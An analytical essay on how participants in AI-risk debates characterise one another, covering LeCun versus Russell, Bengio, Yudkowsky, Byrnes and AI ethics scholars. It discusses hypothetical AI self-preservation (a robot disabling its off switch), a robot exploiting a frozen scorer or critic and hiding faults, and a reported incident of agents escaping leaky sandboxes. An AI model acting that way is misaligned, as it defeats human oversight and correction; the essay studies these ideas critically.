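LeCun's penalty solves Russell's problem as Russell stated it. It fails when designers forget to penalize something, such as locking a door, or make the penalty too small for the stakes. Richard Mallah, who sided with Russell in the thread, pointed out that there are too many caveats to write them all into the objective, and that companies have strong reasons to sell a system before they have got it right. LeCun's remark about the delivered coffee holds only for a single cup. If the robot has to fetch coffee every day for a year, with a 1% chance each day that someone switches it off for good, it will deliver about 96 cups on average instead of 365, so it has far more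 to gain from disabling the switch than a robot that fetches one cup.

LeCun replied that nobody sensible would build such a thing, any more than a carmaker would leave out the brakes. Russell said that people do it "all the time", because engineers normally give a machine a fixed objective, such as getting clicks on social media, that leaves out things people care about. LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. He meant this to show that designers can change an objective when problems appear. Russell thought the example proved his own case, since Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reaches billions of people. The example supports both of them, because Facebook made the mistake and then corrected it. It leaves open whether people could correct a mistake in a system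 more capable than they are.

Bengio tried to summarize both sides fairly. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of fixing badly specified values, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk when the stakes were existential. Zador agreed with much of the summary. LeCun made two comments, one of which was that his defensive AI systems would be like police, not an army. Bengio came close to passing an ideological Turing test in public, where the people he described could correct him.

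Bengio also objected on technical grounds to LeCun's proposal that AI systems could set the objectives of other, equally powerful AI systems. LeCun compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces images, for example, and another learns to tell them from real ones. Bengio replied that the judging networks tend to be biased. A generator trained against a fixed judging network learns to repeatedly produce one thing that the network rates highly.

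Russell was less fair to LeCun than Bengio was. LeCun quoted a Vanity Fair interview in which Russell had said that LeCun's view of self-preservation was "simply and mathematically false" and that people had explained the point to him "in very simple terms". LeCun took this to mean that Russell thought him stupid. Russell had not used the word, but he had implied that LeCun couldn't follow an easy argument. LeCun then stated the argument correctly and said that it would matter only in a "fantasy world" where people were clever enough to build super-intelligent machines and foolish enough to give them terrible objectives. Russell's description, which attributed the disagreement to incomprehension, was therefore inaccurate, at least by 2019. But it was about one person, and the two men still argued at length about the substance.

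Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, was trying to prove theorems about instrumental convergence when the debate took place. Reviewing it more than a year later, he called it "really, really confused" and argued against including it in LessWrong's collection of the best posts of 2019. His main complaint was that both sides should have agreed on an environment that represents the real world and on their beliefs about what objectives an AI might have, and then debated how probable it is that seeking power is the best strategy. He suggested that people who worry about what training produces could instead ask how probable it is that a system learns to seek power.

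Judged this way, Russell showed only that disabling a human is optimal for one objective in one very small world. LeCun's safeguards are a reason to think the probability is lower in practice, but he didn't estimate it. Zador came closest to Turner's question when he guessed that killing all humans would be optimal in almost no scenarios, but he gave no calculation, and killing everyone is much narrower than seeking power. Turner often agreed with Russell and Bengio but thought LeCun and Zador sometimes made good points, such as that people choose an AI's objective, so someone has to explain why that objective would reward seeking power.

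### "Bad faith" in April 2023

In April 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, LeCun and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on Twitter. LeCun repeated his 2019 argument that people already use law to control entities with superhuman abilities, namely corporations. Yudkowsky replied that groups of people don't become much smarter as they grow, and gave the example of the chess champion Garry Kasparov beating a huge crowd of opponents led by four grandmasters. Yudkowsky also doubted that all of Meta's employees put together were more brilliant in every way than the mathematician John von Neumann. One LessWrong commenter, who thought Yudkowsky had the better case overall, objected to the chess example because a chess player makes one move at a time, while a company with more people can do more things at once.

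The exchange also became personal. LeCun accused Yudkowsky of scaring teenagers, and Yudkowsky answered that LeCun was a lead employee at Facebook and had contributed to many cases of teenage depression. LeCun said that doing a PhD and getting work past an advisor and peer reviewers teaches scientists not to delude themselves. The remark was pointed because Yudkowsky is self-taught, and it didn't answer his arguments.

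Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, published the conversation with commentary and concluded that LeCun was arguing in bad faith. He promised not to cover LeCun again unless LeCun changed his views substantially or his actions became far more important, and asked readers to call him out if he broke the promise.

Mowshowitz had also written that LeCun believed AI posed zero threat. A commenter objected that the tweet he had linked to neither stated nor implied this. The commenter, who was not a skeptic and put the chance of a takeoff lasting only months at more than 10%, read LeCun as saying that the problem looked manageable in a variety of ways, so people should push ahead and reconsider if the outlook became bleak. Mowshowitz answered that he had seen LeCun express the "zero threat" view many times over several months, but he edited the line so that it would not distract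 from his main point.

Mowshowitz did have some evidence. LeCun had written that until someone had a halfway credible design for such a system, people were "discussing the sex of angels", an expression for a pointless theological dispute. He added that the worst that could happen was that engineers would fail to make the systems safe and so would not deploy them. Mowshowitz said that this logically meant zero risk. The commenter granted that LeCun's risk estimate was unreasonably low but wanted to separate "there is no threat" from "we will be able to see the threat and we will stop". Someone who believes the second might support measuring the danger and building institutions that can slow development. On this account, the real disagreement is about how much warning people will get and whether companies like Meta would stop.

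The charitable reading soon became harder to sustain, when LeCun called it "preposterous" to think that intelligent systems would inevitably want to take over or would destroy humanity through negligence. He said someone would have to design them to do so. This goes further than saying that engineers can manage the problem, because it rules out an accident. When he discussed Bengio's worries with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on Facebook, LeCun doubted that Bengio feared "a Yuddite-style uncontrollable 'hard takeoff'". The pun on Yudkowsky and Luddite is mocking, though one LessWrong reader found it "really rather clever". Aaronson pointed out that Hinton, whom LeCun had also cited, had called it "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity.

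Mowshowitz's treatment of LeCun meets more of the criteria for stereotyping than Russell's does. "Zero threat" overstated the tweet he cited, though LeCun said things close to it. There is little evidence for "bad faith", which is a claim about motive, because LeCun had been making roughly the same arguments since 2019. He could be dismissive, and even evasive, and still believe what he said. Mowshowitz's promise to stop covering LeCun closed the discussion, at least on his side, though he left room for a change of views. But he was describing one man, not skeptics in general, and he corrected the line when a reader challenged it.

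Anonymous commenters on the post were harsher. One said that LeCun was functioning as a troll and had no thought-out position on AI risk, which is hard to reconcile with the five points he gave in 2019. Another guessed that he thought he had higher status than his opponents and so wasn't trying very hard. A third suggested pressing Mark Zuckerberg to replace him. Others disagreed, and one recommended briefly explaining why the obvious safety plan wouldn't work instead of assuming that somebody had already answered every objection. Because these comments are anonymous, they are evidence only of the mood of one thread.

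### Stating LeCun's view for him

In another LessWrong thread, a reader asked for something like an ideological Turing test, in which someone would state what LeCun was really claiming in terms that people familiar with the case for AI risk would understand. The reader thought LeCun's recent posts mostly failed to address the arguments for AI risk, but found it hard to believe he didn't know them because people had explained them to him so often.

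One reply gathered LeCun's posts and explained the assumptions behind them. He expects alignment, making an AI's goals match what people want, to be manageable and easier than many claim. He thinks all intelligence is specialized, so he rejects the idea that a system will suddenly acquire a general ability that makes it better at everything. He expects engineers to build a prototype, test it on a small scale, fix the problems and only then deploy it widely, so he also rejects the claim that people will get only one chance to make a superintelligence safe.

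The same reply called LeCun's virus example a very good point and strengthened it. Image-recognition systems can misclassify a picture after changes too small for a person to see. If the most advanced AI systems keep such weaknesses, people with weapons designed to exploit them might have a chance against a superintelligence. LeCun hadn't made that argument in the posts quoted. The writer was trying to find the best version of his view, which shows that they didn't think him too stupid to matter.

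Ivan Vendrov, who wrote about LeCun's technical plans, gave another reason for the disagreement. If LeCun's preferred kind of AI became dominant, Vendrov wrote, safety work would resemble work on self-driving cars. Engineers could understand and debug each part on its own, but would have to invest heavily in testing how the parts behaved together in many environments. On this view, LeCun's optimism depends partly on the kind of AI he expects.

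LeCun explained his technical views at length on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2024. A safety-minded listener, who listened "with the intent to better understand his position", published long extracts in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*. LeCun told Fridman that large language models lack four things that intelligent beings have: an understanding of the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. He said text alone won't supply them because it contains too little information. A large model is trained on about 2 × 10^13 bytes of text, whereas a four-year-old has taken in about 10^15 bytes through the eyes, or fifty times as much.

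The listener checked this and found the text estimate about right, but one source put the optic nerve's capacity at a tenth of LeCun's figure, which would make the ratio about five. The listener also warned that what a child sees probably contains far less useful information than the raw count suggests. The listener later corrected the notes after a reader complained.

LeCun then argued that "AI doomers" wrongly imagine superintelligence as an event, in which somebody discovers the secret and turns on the machine. He expects the first systems to be about as smart as a cat and to improve gradually, while people learn to add guardrails. He also expects many groups to build such systems, so good ones can police any that go rogue. He compared this process to the development of the turbojet, which became reliable through decades of refinement without any mathematical proof of safety. He called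 it "ridiculous" to think that getting a guardrail slightly wrong would kill everyone.

The listener thought the turbojet analogy broke down in several ways and wished Fridman had pressed LeCun on it. Even so, the notes end with a fair list of the differences. LeCun doubts that language models lead to superintelligence, expects a slow takeoff, worries most about a few companies controlling AI, and thinks that many AI systems can keep one another in check. The listener wrote that LeCun's other views "start to make more sense" given his doubts about language models, and came away less certain about the path to transformative AI. A commenter on the notes found LeCun's confidence so arrogant that it "borders on obscene".

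### What would go into the cost module

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, examined LeCun's own design in more detail than any of these writers. LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* sketches an AI loosely modeled on the brain. The system uses a world model to predict the results of possible actions and looks for the actions with the lowest cost. Part of that cost comes from the Intrinsic Cost module, which represents the system's "discomfort" as a single number, much like pain or hunger in an animal. A separate module, the trainable critic, learns to anticipate future costs. The Intrinsic Cost module does not learn, because LeCun wanted to prevent an "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors".

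The module therefore determines what the system tries to do. LeCun wrote that it might include hunger (measured as low energy reserves), pain, curiosity, and social drives, such as finding praise from people rewarding and their pain unpleasant. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), Byrnes argued that these suggestions, followed literally, would more likely produce a dangerous system than a kind one.

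He began with the selfish drives that LeCun had listed, again arguing from instrumental convergence. A system built to avoid hunger would have a reason to make sure that people couldn't refuse to recharge it, so it might manipulate them or find its own power supply. Similarly, a system built to avoid pain or satisfy its curiosity would have a reason to keep people from hurting it or leaving its curiosity unsatisfied.

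Designers might try removing these drives. Byrnes answered that the system may not work at all without curiosity, and that a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell causes the same problem. Designers might instead treat the system well, since people feel hunger and pain and can still be lovely colleagues. Byrnes replied that people also have drives toward friendship and kindness, and that a sociopath, who feels hunger and pain too, doesn't become kind just because others are kind to him.

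So the design depends on the social drives. LeCun had described them in a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how to build them. He imagined people watching video from the robot's cameras and scoring each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is feeling joy, praising the robot, or in pain. Engineers would train a neural network to predict a combined score for any new frame, then freeze the network inside the Intrinsic Cost module.

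A robot with this module could get an excellent score by strapping people into beds and giving them endless heroin, if they were delirious enough to keep thanking it. Byrnes said he saw no strong reason to rule this out, though he did not claim that the robot would necessarily do it.

Two modules would have to generalize correctly for the robot to avoid such plans. The frozen scorer has to judge scenes unlike any that people labeled, and the critic has to judge plans unlike any that the robot has tried. Machine learning systems often fail on unfamiliar inputs, and the robot would be searching for the cases where they fail. Suppose the robot gets high scores for watching films of happy people. It might edit the films and discover that some odd texture produces an enormous score. A capable robot choosing among new technologies could similarly find errors in the critic, and it would treat a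 plan that the critic mistakenly rated highly as a good solution. Bengio raised a simpler version of this problem in 2019 with his point about fixed judges.

Byrnes's heroin example depends on his guess about LeCun's design, and he allowed that LeCun might say, "No you moron, that's not what I meant". His broader claim, which does not depend on that guess, is that nobody yet knows how to write a cost function that gives strong reason to expect a system to care about people or stay under their control, while being capable enough to do science. LeCun had told Russell in 2019 that designing objectives for machines would be much easier than designing them for people, since engineers can modify a machine directly. The frozen cost module is consistent with this, because engineers could replace a bad one between versions. But they would have to notice the fault first, and the robot might have a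 reason to hide it.

Byrnes also argued that LeCun had treated the question too briefly, even for an early sketch. He compared the sketch to a plan for engineering a new intelligent species that had only a few vague sentences on how to make it care about people. He thought people would halt the rest of that research until someone had solved the problem, rather than leave it as a detail to fill in later.

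Byrnes was friendly toward LeCun. He called him more qualified than most to work on alignment, offered to talk, and suggested his own introduction to the subject because he and LeCun share many assumptions about what advanced AI will look like. He was blunter in a reply to a commenter, saying that LeCun's paper made no progress on alignment. But he quoted LeCun at length, marked his own guesses as guesses, and criticized the design without speculating about LeCun's motives. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, another writer's reply to Byrnes, proposes changes to LeCun's design (H-JEPA) that might meet the objections. Byrnes published his critique, one of the best discussions of LeCun's ideas, on May 8, 2023, twelve days after Mowshowitz had promised to stop writing about LeCun.

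### The 2025 book and LeCun since Meta

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the research institute that Yudkowsky founded, criticized LeCun's safety plan, which is to make AI submissive to people. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, a supplement on the book's website, they say his main presentation of the idea has so few specifics that it is hard to criticize. They argue that training a young AI to act a certain way is little evidence of what it will pursue once it becomes much more capable, and that companies are no more able to make an AI care about guardrails than to make it want a wonderful future for everyone.

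This argument works better against the language models that companies sell now than against LeCun's design. LeCun agrees, as he told Fridman, that nobody can reliably control language models. He proposes instead a system that chooses its actions by minimizing a cost function that engineers have written and that includes the guardrails. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, a summary of one of his talks, describes such systems as safe by construction. Yudkowsky and Soares would have to show that engineers can't write the cost function correctly, as Byrnes tried to do. They are right that LeCun has supplied few details about how to write it.

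Yudkowsky and Soares have a stronger case on LeCun's predictions. In 2023, he said that language models were too hard to control to be "the type of system that we are going to give agency to", and that companies would never connect them to the internet and let them do whatever they want. Yudkowsky and Soares point to a language model called Truth Terminal, which ran in a loop and posted freely to Twitter, and to the many companies promoting AI agents by 2025. They agree with LeCun that giving such systems agency would be crazy, but object that people did it anyway. Their criticism is accurate and limited to his own predictions.

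The prediction failed more badly in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun blamed OpenAI's engineers. He said the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do", but the sandboxes that should have contained them were "leaky and horribly designed". He considers such incidents totally preventable. But in 2019 he had said that people would have to be stupid or incompetent to build powerful machines without proper safeguards. By his own account, a leading AI company was that incompetent. This supports Russell's claim that clever people do make such mistakes, though LeCun can still argue that better engineering would prevent them.

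LeCun has left Meta and now runs AMI Labs, which builds world models, systems that learn to predict how the physical world behaves. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers large language models a dead end. *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he has been raising $1 billion for the company while warning that other AI companies face a "big bubble explosion" unless they raise prices. He doesn't think human-level AI is impossible or necessarily remote. He told Fridman that it would take at least a decade and probably much more, but according to Digital Watch he has also said that it could arrive within five to ten years by another route. His confidence must therefore rest mainly on his belief that people will be able to control it.

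LeCun has become more confident that the risk is low, or at least more outspoken about it. He told Forlini that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Mowshowitz's "zero threat" is a much fairer description of this interview than of the tweet he cited in 2023. In his book *The God Test*, the journalist Robert Wright complains about LeCun's "confident reassurances." Wright argues that LeCun should be less sure of himself because AI systems learned to write code before anyone tried to teach them, which is relevant to LeCun's claim that dangerous behavior has to be designed. But a blogger who quotes the passage in a review, also called *The God Test*, says Wright relies on a partly mistaken history of language models to argue that machines discover things unexpectedly.

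LeCun's own descriptions of his opponents are much harsher. He told Forlini that effective altruism, a movement for doing good as effectively as possible in which many people worry about AI, is "super toxic", that its followers at AI companies suffer from "paranoia", and that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, is "completely deluded". In a post quoted in NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026), he accused Amodei of hyping the dangers of AI so that governments would outlaw open models, which anyone can download and run, and leave him in control. Amodei had warned the United States Senate in 2023 that companies cannot control open models after releasing them, but he said in July 2026 that Anthropic had never advocated banning them. A safety writer who said about skeptics what LeCun says about effective altruists would clearly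 be attributing disagreement to a defect in the people who disagree, and applying that explanation to a group.

### Whether his salary explains his views

Several LessWrong commenters thought in 2023 that LeCun's job explained his opinions. They quoted the novelist Upton Sinclair's remark that it is difficult to make a man understand something "when his salary depends on his not understanding it". One thought LeCun wrote his tweets partly for Meta's personnel department. Another doubted this, arguing that an employee who couldn't speak freely could keep quiet, and that Meta surely wasn't ordering LeCun to spend his time ridiculing people on Twitter. A commenter on the Fridman notes compared LeCun to a star quarterback asked whether football should be banned because of brain injuries.

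LeCun had a financial interest in open models. His employer, Meta, was releasing its Llama language models for other people to build on, and he told Fridman that the company could still make money while giving them away. Strict rules for powerful models could have threatened that plan. He may also have sincerely believed, as he said, that a few companies controlling everyone's information would endanger democracy.

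His other opinions fit the explanation less well. He kept telling the public that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence while Meta was investing in them, which would not obviously have pleased his employer. He has also left Meta, and he is now more dismissive of the danger than before. As the founder of AMI Labs, he now benefits if investors believe that language models are a dead end and that his kind of AI is safe, but he held both opinions before he founded it. Bengio and Hinton also built their careers on neural networks but came to the opposite conclusion about the risk.

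LeCun's financial interest is fair to mention, but who pays him doesn't affect whether engineers can write a safe cost function or correct a bad one in time. LeCun's account of Amodei's motives has the same weakness, because Amodei could want to control AI and still be right that AI is dangerous.

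## AI ethics scholars, from "Stochastic Parrots" to the present

Safety writers argue with Yann LeCun mainly about whether advanced AI will be dangerous. They argue with AI ethics scholars about that too, but at least as much about which dangers deserve attention and money. The dispute with ethics scholars intensified in March 2023, when a safety organization cited a paper by ethics scholars to support its own warning and the scholars publicly objected.

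### What "Stochastic Parrots" argued

A language model is a program that learns to predict text, such as the next word in a sentence. Between 2019 and 2021, language models grew from about 340 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in Google's BERT to about 1.6 trillion in its Switch-C. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether anyone had thought enough about the risks of this growth. Gebru then co-led a team at Google that studied AI ethics. According to *Stochastic Parrots*, an article in the magazine Science for the People, Google fired her after she refused to take her name off the paper. Google described her departure as a resignation.

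Bender and colleagues began with the environment. They cited an estimate by Emma Strubell and others that one unusually compute-intensive way of training a model had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, nearly sixty times what an average person causes in a year. They objected that the harm would fall on people the models did not serve. For example, rising seas may put the Maldives under water by 2100, yet nobody was building large language models in Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

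Bender and colleagues next argued that models repeat the prejudices in their training data, and that even an enormous amount of text from the web does not represent everyone, because the sample narrows at each step of collection. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. The engineers behind another large dataset threw out every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex. This removes pornography, but it also removes many pages that gay and transgender people wrote for one another.

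The title comes from the argument that a language model learns only from words and their order, with no access to what the words refer to or what a writer meant by them. Bender and colleagues concluded that it strings words together according to probability, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance). Readers supply the meaning because they naturally assume that someone meant something by a fluent sentence, which makes errors and prejudices harder to notice. In one of their examples, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned the "good morning" in his Facebook post into "attack them".

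Some of the claims about harm don't depend on the claim about meaning. Someone who thinks today's models understand language quite well can still accept that their training data is skewed and that a company should answer for what its product writes. Of these claims, only the one about meaning has to cover systems built since. The experiments that Bender and colleagues cited for it tested models of BERT's generation and can't settle what later models do.

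Most of the remedies proposed in "Stochastic Parrots" were modest and practical. The paper recommended that researchers report how much energy they use and collect no more data than they can afford to document. It also recommended that teams hold a "pre-mortem" before starting a project, in which they imagine that it has failed and work backward to the causes. It suggested watermarks that would let people detect machine-written text. It did not discuss human extinction or the people who worry about it.

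### The pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. The letter opens with the claim that "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research". The footnote to that claim lists "Stochastic Parrots" together with Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Russell's *Human Compatible*.

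Bender and colleagues had argued that language models do not understand language at all, and that part of the harm comes from people who think they do. They had not written about systems with human-competitive intelligence, so the institute was citing them for a claim whose premise they rejected. It could fairly have cited them for the narrower claim that language models carry risks.

Margaret Mitchell, who had co-written the paper under a joke name, said the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). On March 31 all four issued a joint statement in response through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru had founded after leaving Google.

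In that statement (DAIR, 2023), they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks, which they noted they had proposed themselves. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these ideas, and they blamed "a dangerous ideology called longtermism" for directing attention to hypothetical risks. Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the distant future matter enormously. They said the letter addressed none of the harms that AI systems were already causing, including worker exploitation and data theft, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products produce. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, such as gig workers, artists, and workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering a model's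 output.

Parts of this reply were also inaccurate. The institute had briefly raised synthetic media and concentrated power. It had asked whether machines should "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth", said that unelected technology leaders must not make such decisions, and called for liability for harm caused by AI. It had not mentioned exploited workers or stolen data. The statement also associated the institute with a future of "radically enhanced posthumans" and trillions of digital people. Some of the institute's supporters may hope for that, but in its letter the institute asked, as a warning, whether anyone should build nonhuman minds that might "replace us".

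The institute got the paper wrong, but it did not insult the four scholars, attribute bad motives to them or generalize about their field. The mistake looks like neglect, because an institute that held Bender and Gebru in contempt would hardly have used them as authorities, and careful thought about their paper would have revealed the mismatch. The scholars' reply came closer to stereotyping. They described academics enjoying an "AI summer" as "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley", which explains a whole group's opinions by its funding.

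### The TESCREAL thesis and its critics

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, later developed the charge of ideology into a general theory. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements that they regard as one bundle. Transhumanists want to enhance humans with technology. Extropians and cosmists look forward to settling space and creating new kinds of mind, and singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence fairly soon. The other three are rationalism (a community formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky that tries to improve people's reasoning), effective altruism and longtermism.

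DAIR's page *The TESCREAL Bundle* starts with the question of how artificial general intelligence (AGI) became the AI industry's main goal. In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres trace the values behind this goal to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They say that discriminatory attitudes like those of the eugenicists are still widespread among people trying to build AGI. In their view, the resulting systems harm marginalized groups and centralize power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" lets the builders evade accountability. They urge researchers to work on defined tasks for which safety protocols are possible.

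That recommendation does not depend on the history behind it, and it would please some of the people they criticize, including Yudkowsky, who also thinks that nobody should be building AGI.

Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* is one of the fullest replies, and it begins with what the term gets right. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely because he expects AI to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people will die if the AI that could save them is delayed. Yet they share assumptions that an outsider would find strange, such as that human minds are not special and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who seem to agree on nothing but turn out to have much in common when someone has to explain American politics to a medieval peasant.

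Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding all of them. An effective altruist may worry about AI without caring about transhumanism or space settlement. Torres also draws heavily on thought experiments, such as whether a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could outweigh many certain deaths. Brennan replies that moral philosophers routinely debate repugnant cases, and that Torres offers little evidence that anyone in these movements has acted on the repugnant conclusions. Large effective altruist funders split their money between people alive today and future generations.

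Torres also fears that longtermists would neglect climate change. Brennan replies that caring about future people is a reason to care more about the climate, and that the real disagreement is factual. If AI might kill everyone within thirty years, it makes sense to worry about AI first, and if it won't, it doesn't. I find this the most useful point in the exchange for a reader who wants to know what would change either side's mind, 

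since nothing in the history of eugenics bears on how soon a dangerous system could exist.

Brennan is harder on Torres personally than the essay requires. Torres has called for society to slow or completely halt technological innovation. Brennan allows that Torres may have put this more strongly than they meant it, but asks what would then happen to premature babies on ventilators. Brennan also accuses Torres, who supports a moratorium on AI research, of lacking intellectual honesty about how governments would enforce one. But Brennan quotes Torres at length and responds only to Torres's arguments, without characterizing ethics scholars as a class.

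Torres also departs from the usual picture of an ethics scholar who finds talk of catastrophe absurd. Brennan quotes Torres as writing that, if advanced technologies keep developing at the current rate, a global catastrophe is almost certainly "a matter of when rather than if". Like Yudkowsky, Torres expects disaster and wants to stop AI research.

Other critics say that the acronym runs distinct ideas together, and that preventing an AI catastrophe would be worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe. They are right about the argument for existential risk, since whether a machine would resist being switched off does not depend on the intellectual ancestry of the person asking. Gebru and Torres could reply that they were explaining why companies are racing to build AGI, and that ancestry does matter to that question. Even so, a single label that traces seven movements to eugenics generalizes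 about a very large group of people and attributes their views to a discreditable source.

### How safety writers describe ethics scholars

In 2022 Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist who takes existential risk seriously, described AI ethics researchers and AI alignment researchers as two factions. She wrote that ethics researchers concentrate on privacy and on bias, such as when a system gives women lower credit limits than it would give men. Alignment researchers worry that people will lose the ability to oversee more powerful systems. She suggested that alignment was in some ways "just the problem of AI bias writ (terrifyingly) large", because in both cases people hand decisions to systems that they don't fully understand. She thought the fight was unnecessary, noting that climate scientists who study the present effects of warming don't usually condemn colleagues who study its long-term effects.

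Piper's description is friendly and accurate but narrow. Bender and colleagues wrote about bias and misuse, but also about energy, accountability and how fluent text misleads people. DAIR's statement a year later was mostly about labor and corporate power. A scholar who thinks the main problem is that a few companies decide everything would not see her work as repairing biased data.

One reader on a forum popular with effective altruists agreed with Piper that the two fields should get along but thought they had little in common. The reader argued that bias is a bounded problem, while a system that escapes human control could do almost anything, so alignment researchers would count an AI that merely reproduced American racism among the best 0.01% of outcomes. The reader was ranking outcomes, not calling ethics scholars foolish, though the ranking will sound callous to anyone who studies racism.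 Gebru's firing alarmed the same reader, who thought a company that ignores warnings about racism would be unlikely to listen to stranger ones.

In 2021 Scott Alexander answered the economist Daron Acemoglu, who had written about the harm AI was already doing, in a post titled "Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?" Alexander complained that Acemoglu had concluded from the dangers of present AI that future AI is unimportant, which does not follow. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, cite the post as an example of a wider complaint that ethics scholars dismiss the risk of uncontrollable AI without a sound argument.

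The complaint fits DAIR's statement fairly well. The statement called the risks "hypothetical" and "imaginary" but did not argue that they could never become real. The complaint is less fair to "Stochastic Parrots", which gave a reason for thinking that language models are not minds of any kind. A safety writer can answer that this reason doesn't apply to systems that act on their own, but would then be conceding that the paper made an argument. Acemoglu is an economist, so his reasoning is poor evidence about ethics scholars.

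Steven Byrnes, who had examined LeCun's design patiently, was less generous in a 2023 post. In its title, he called the argument that one AI issue distracts from another "a thinly-disguised fight over group status/politics". He was explaining an argument by a motive, which is a warning sign under the second of the four questions. The charge has some basis, since DAIR's writers were openly dismayed by the letter's "positive media coverage" and cared a good deal about who gets heard. But they also gave reasons, and people who have studied a harm for years may want status because they want somebody to act on that harm.

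Some members of safety forums say that ethics scholars are simply political. Bristow and colleagues quote a description of the scholars' concerns as politically one-sided "pet issues", but withhold the reference to protect individuals, as they did with several others, so readers can't tell who said it or in what setting. Bender and colleagues would accept the word "political" in one sense. They wrote that when engineers build a definition of something like sexual harassment into a product, the product is "necessarily political", because men and women judge such cases differently. Someone who leaves the definition unchanged also takes a side. Calling the scholars political becomes a stereotype when people mean that their findings are not serious.

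A commenter on another forum, who had a background in the social sciences, attributed the hostility to different expectations. In the commenter's view, ethics researchers assume that AI is about as good as it will get in the near future, so they study what it does to communities now. Safety writers expect far more radical change and see ethics researchers as people mending a fence while a tsunami approaches. The commenter thought that each side would adopt the other's priorities if its expectations changed, and that both had good reason to fear the concentration of power.

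This is a serious attempt to understand AI ethics scholars, but it is only half right. Bender and colleagues did doubt that larger models would bring understanding any closer, but they did not expect AI to stand still. They predicted that models would keep growing and warned that size itself brought new risks. DAIR's writers rejected the image of the tsunami, describing the race to build larger systems as "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive", which laws could change.

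Bristow and colleagues describe the two caricatures in order to debunk them. They capitalize the names, Ethics and Alignment, to distinguish the caricatures from real people. The texts already discussed contain some evidence for and against each trait.

| Stereotype | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics scholars dismiss progress in AI as hype | The 2021 paper says that language models understand nothing | The same paper predicts ever larger models and new risks from them |
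| Ethics scholars see every problem as social | DAIR blames the profit motive | The 2021 paper recommends energy reports, data documentation and watermarks |
| Safety writers care only about extinction | Yudkowsky writes about little else | The pause letter also raises propaganda, jobs and legal liability |
| Safety writers see the problem as purely technical | Much of the 2019 debate with LeCun concerned objective functions | The pause letter asks for regulators, audits and new institutions |
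| Safety writers think nobody can stop the race | The pause letter calls the race "out-of-control" | The same letter asks everyone to stop |

Bristow and colleagues find that safety writers generally think people could eventually build agents they cannot control, while ethics scholars think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible, if it is possible at all. This disagreement shapes much else, including how far each side believes the other is acting in good faith. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will look for another reason why well-paid people keep talking about it.

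### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The distraction claim comes in several versions. Bristow and colleagues report the complaint that talk of extinction draws regulators, academics and funders away from harm that is already happening. They also explain how such talk can help technology companies. It can make their products sound powerful, which helps them recruit staff and attract investment. It can also let them call for rules on imaginary future systems while avoiding rules on copyright or surveillance.

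The version about public opinion, that fear of extinction crowds out concern about present harms, is the easiest to test. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants saw headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its immediate effects on society, or described its benefits. The catastrophe headlines raised concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about present harms. Participants were also much more worried about immediate harms than about extinction.

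A student's survey of 82 people also supports this, though the sample is too small to be strong evidence. Respondents who were more concerned about AI safety tended to be more concerned about bias (a correlation of 0.28). Those who answered questions about safety first were no less concerned about bias, and they were somewhat more willing to support policies against it.

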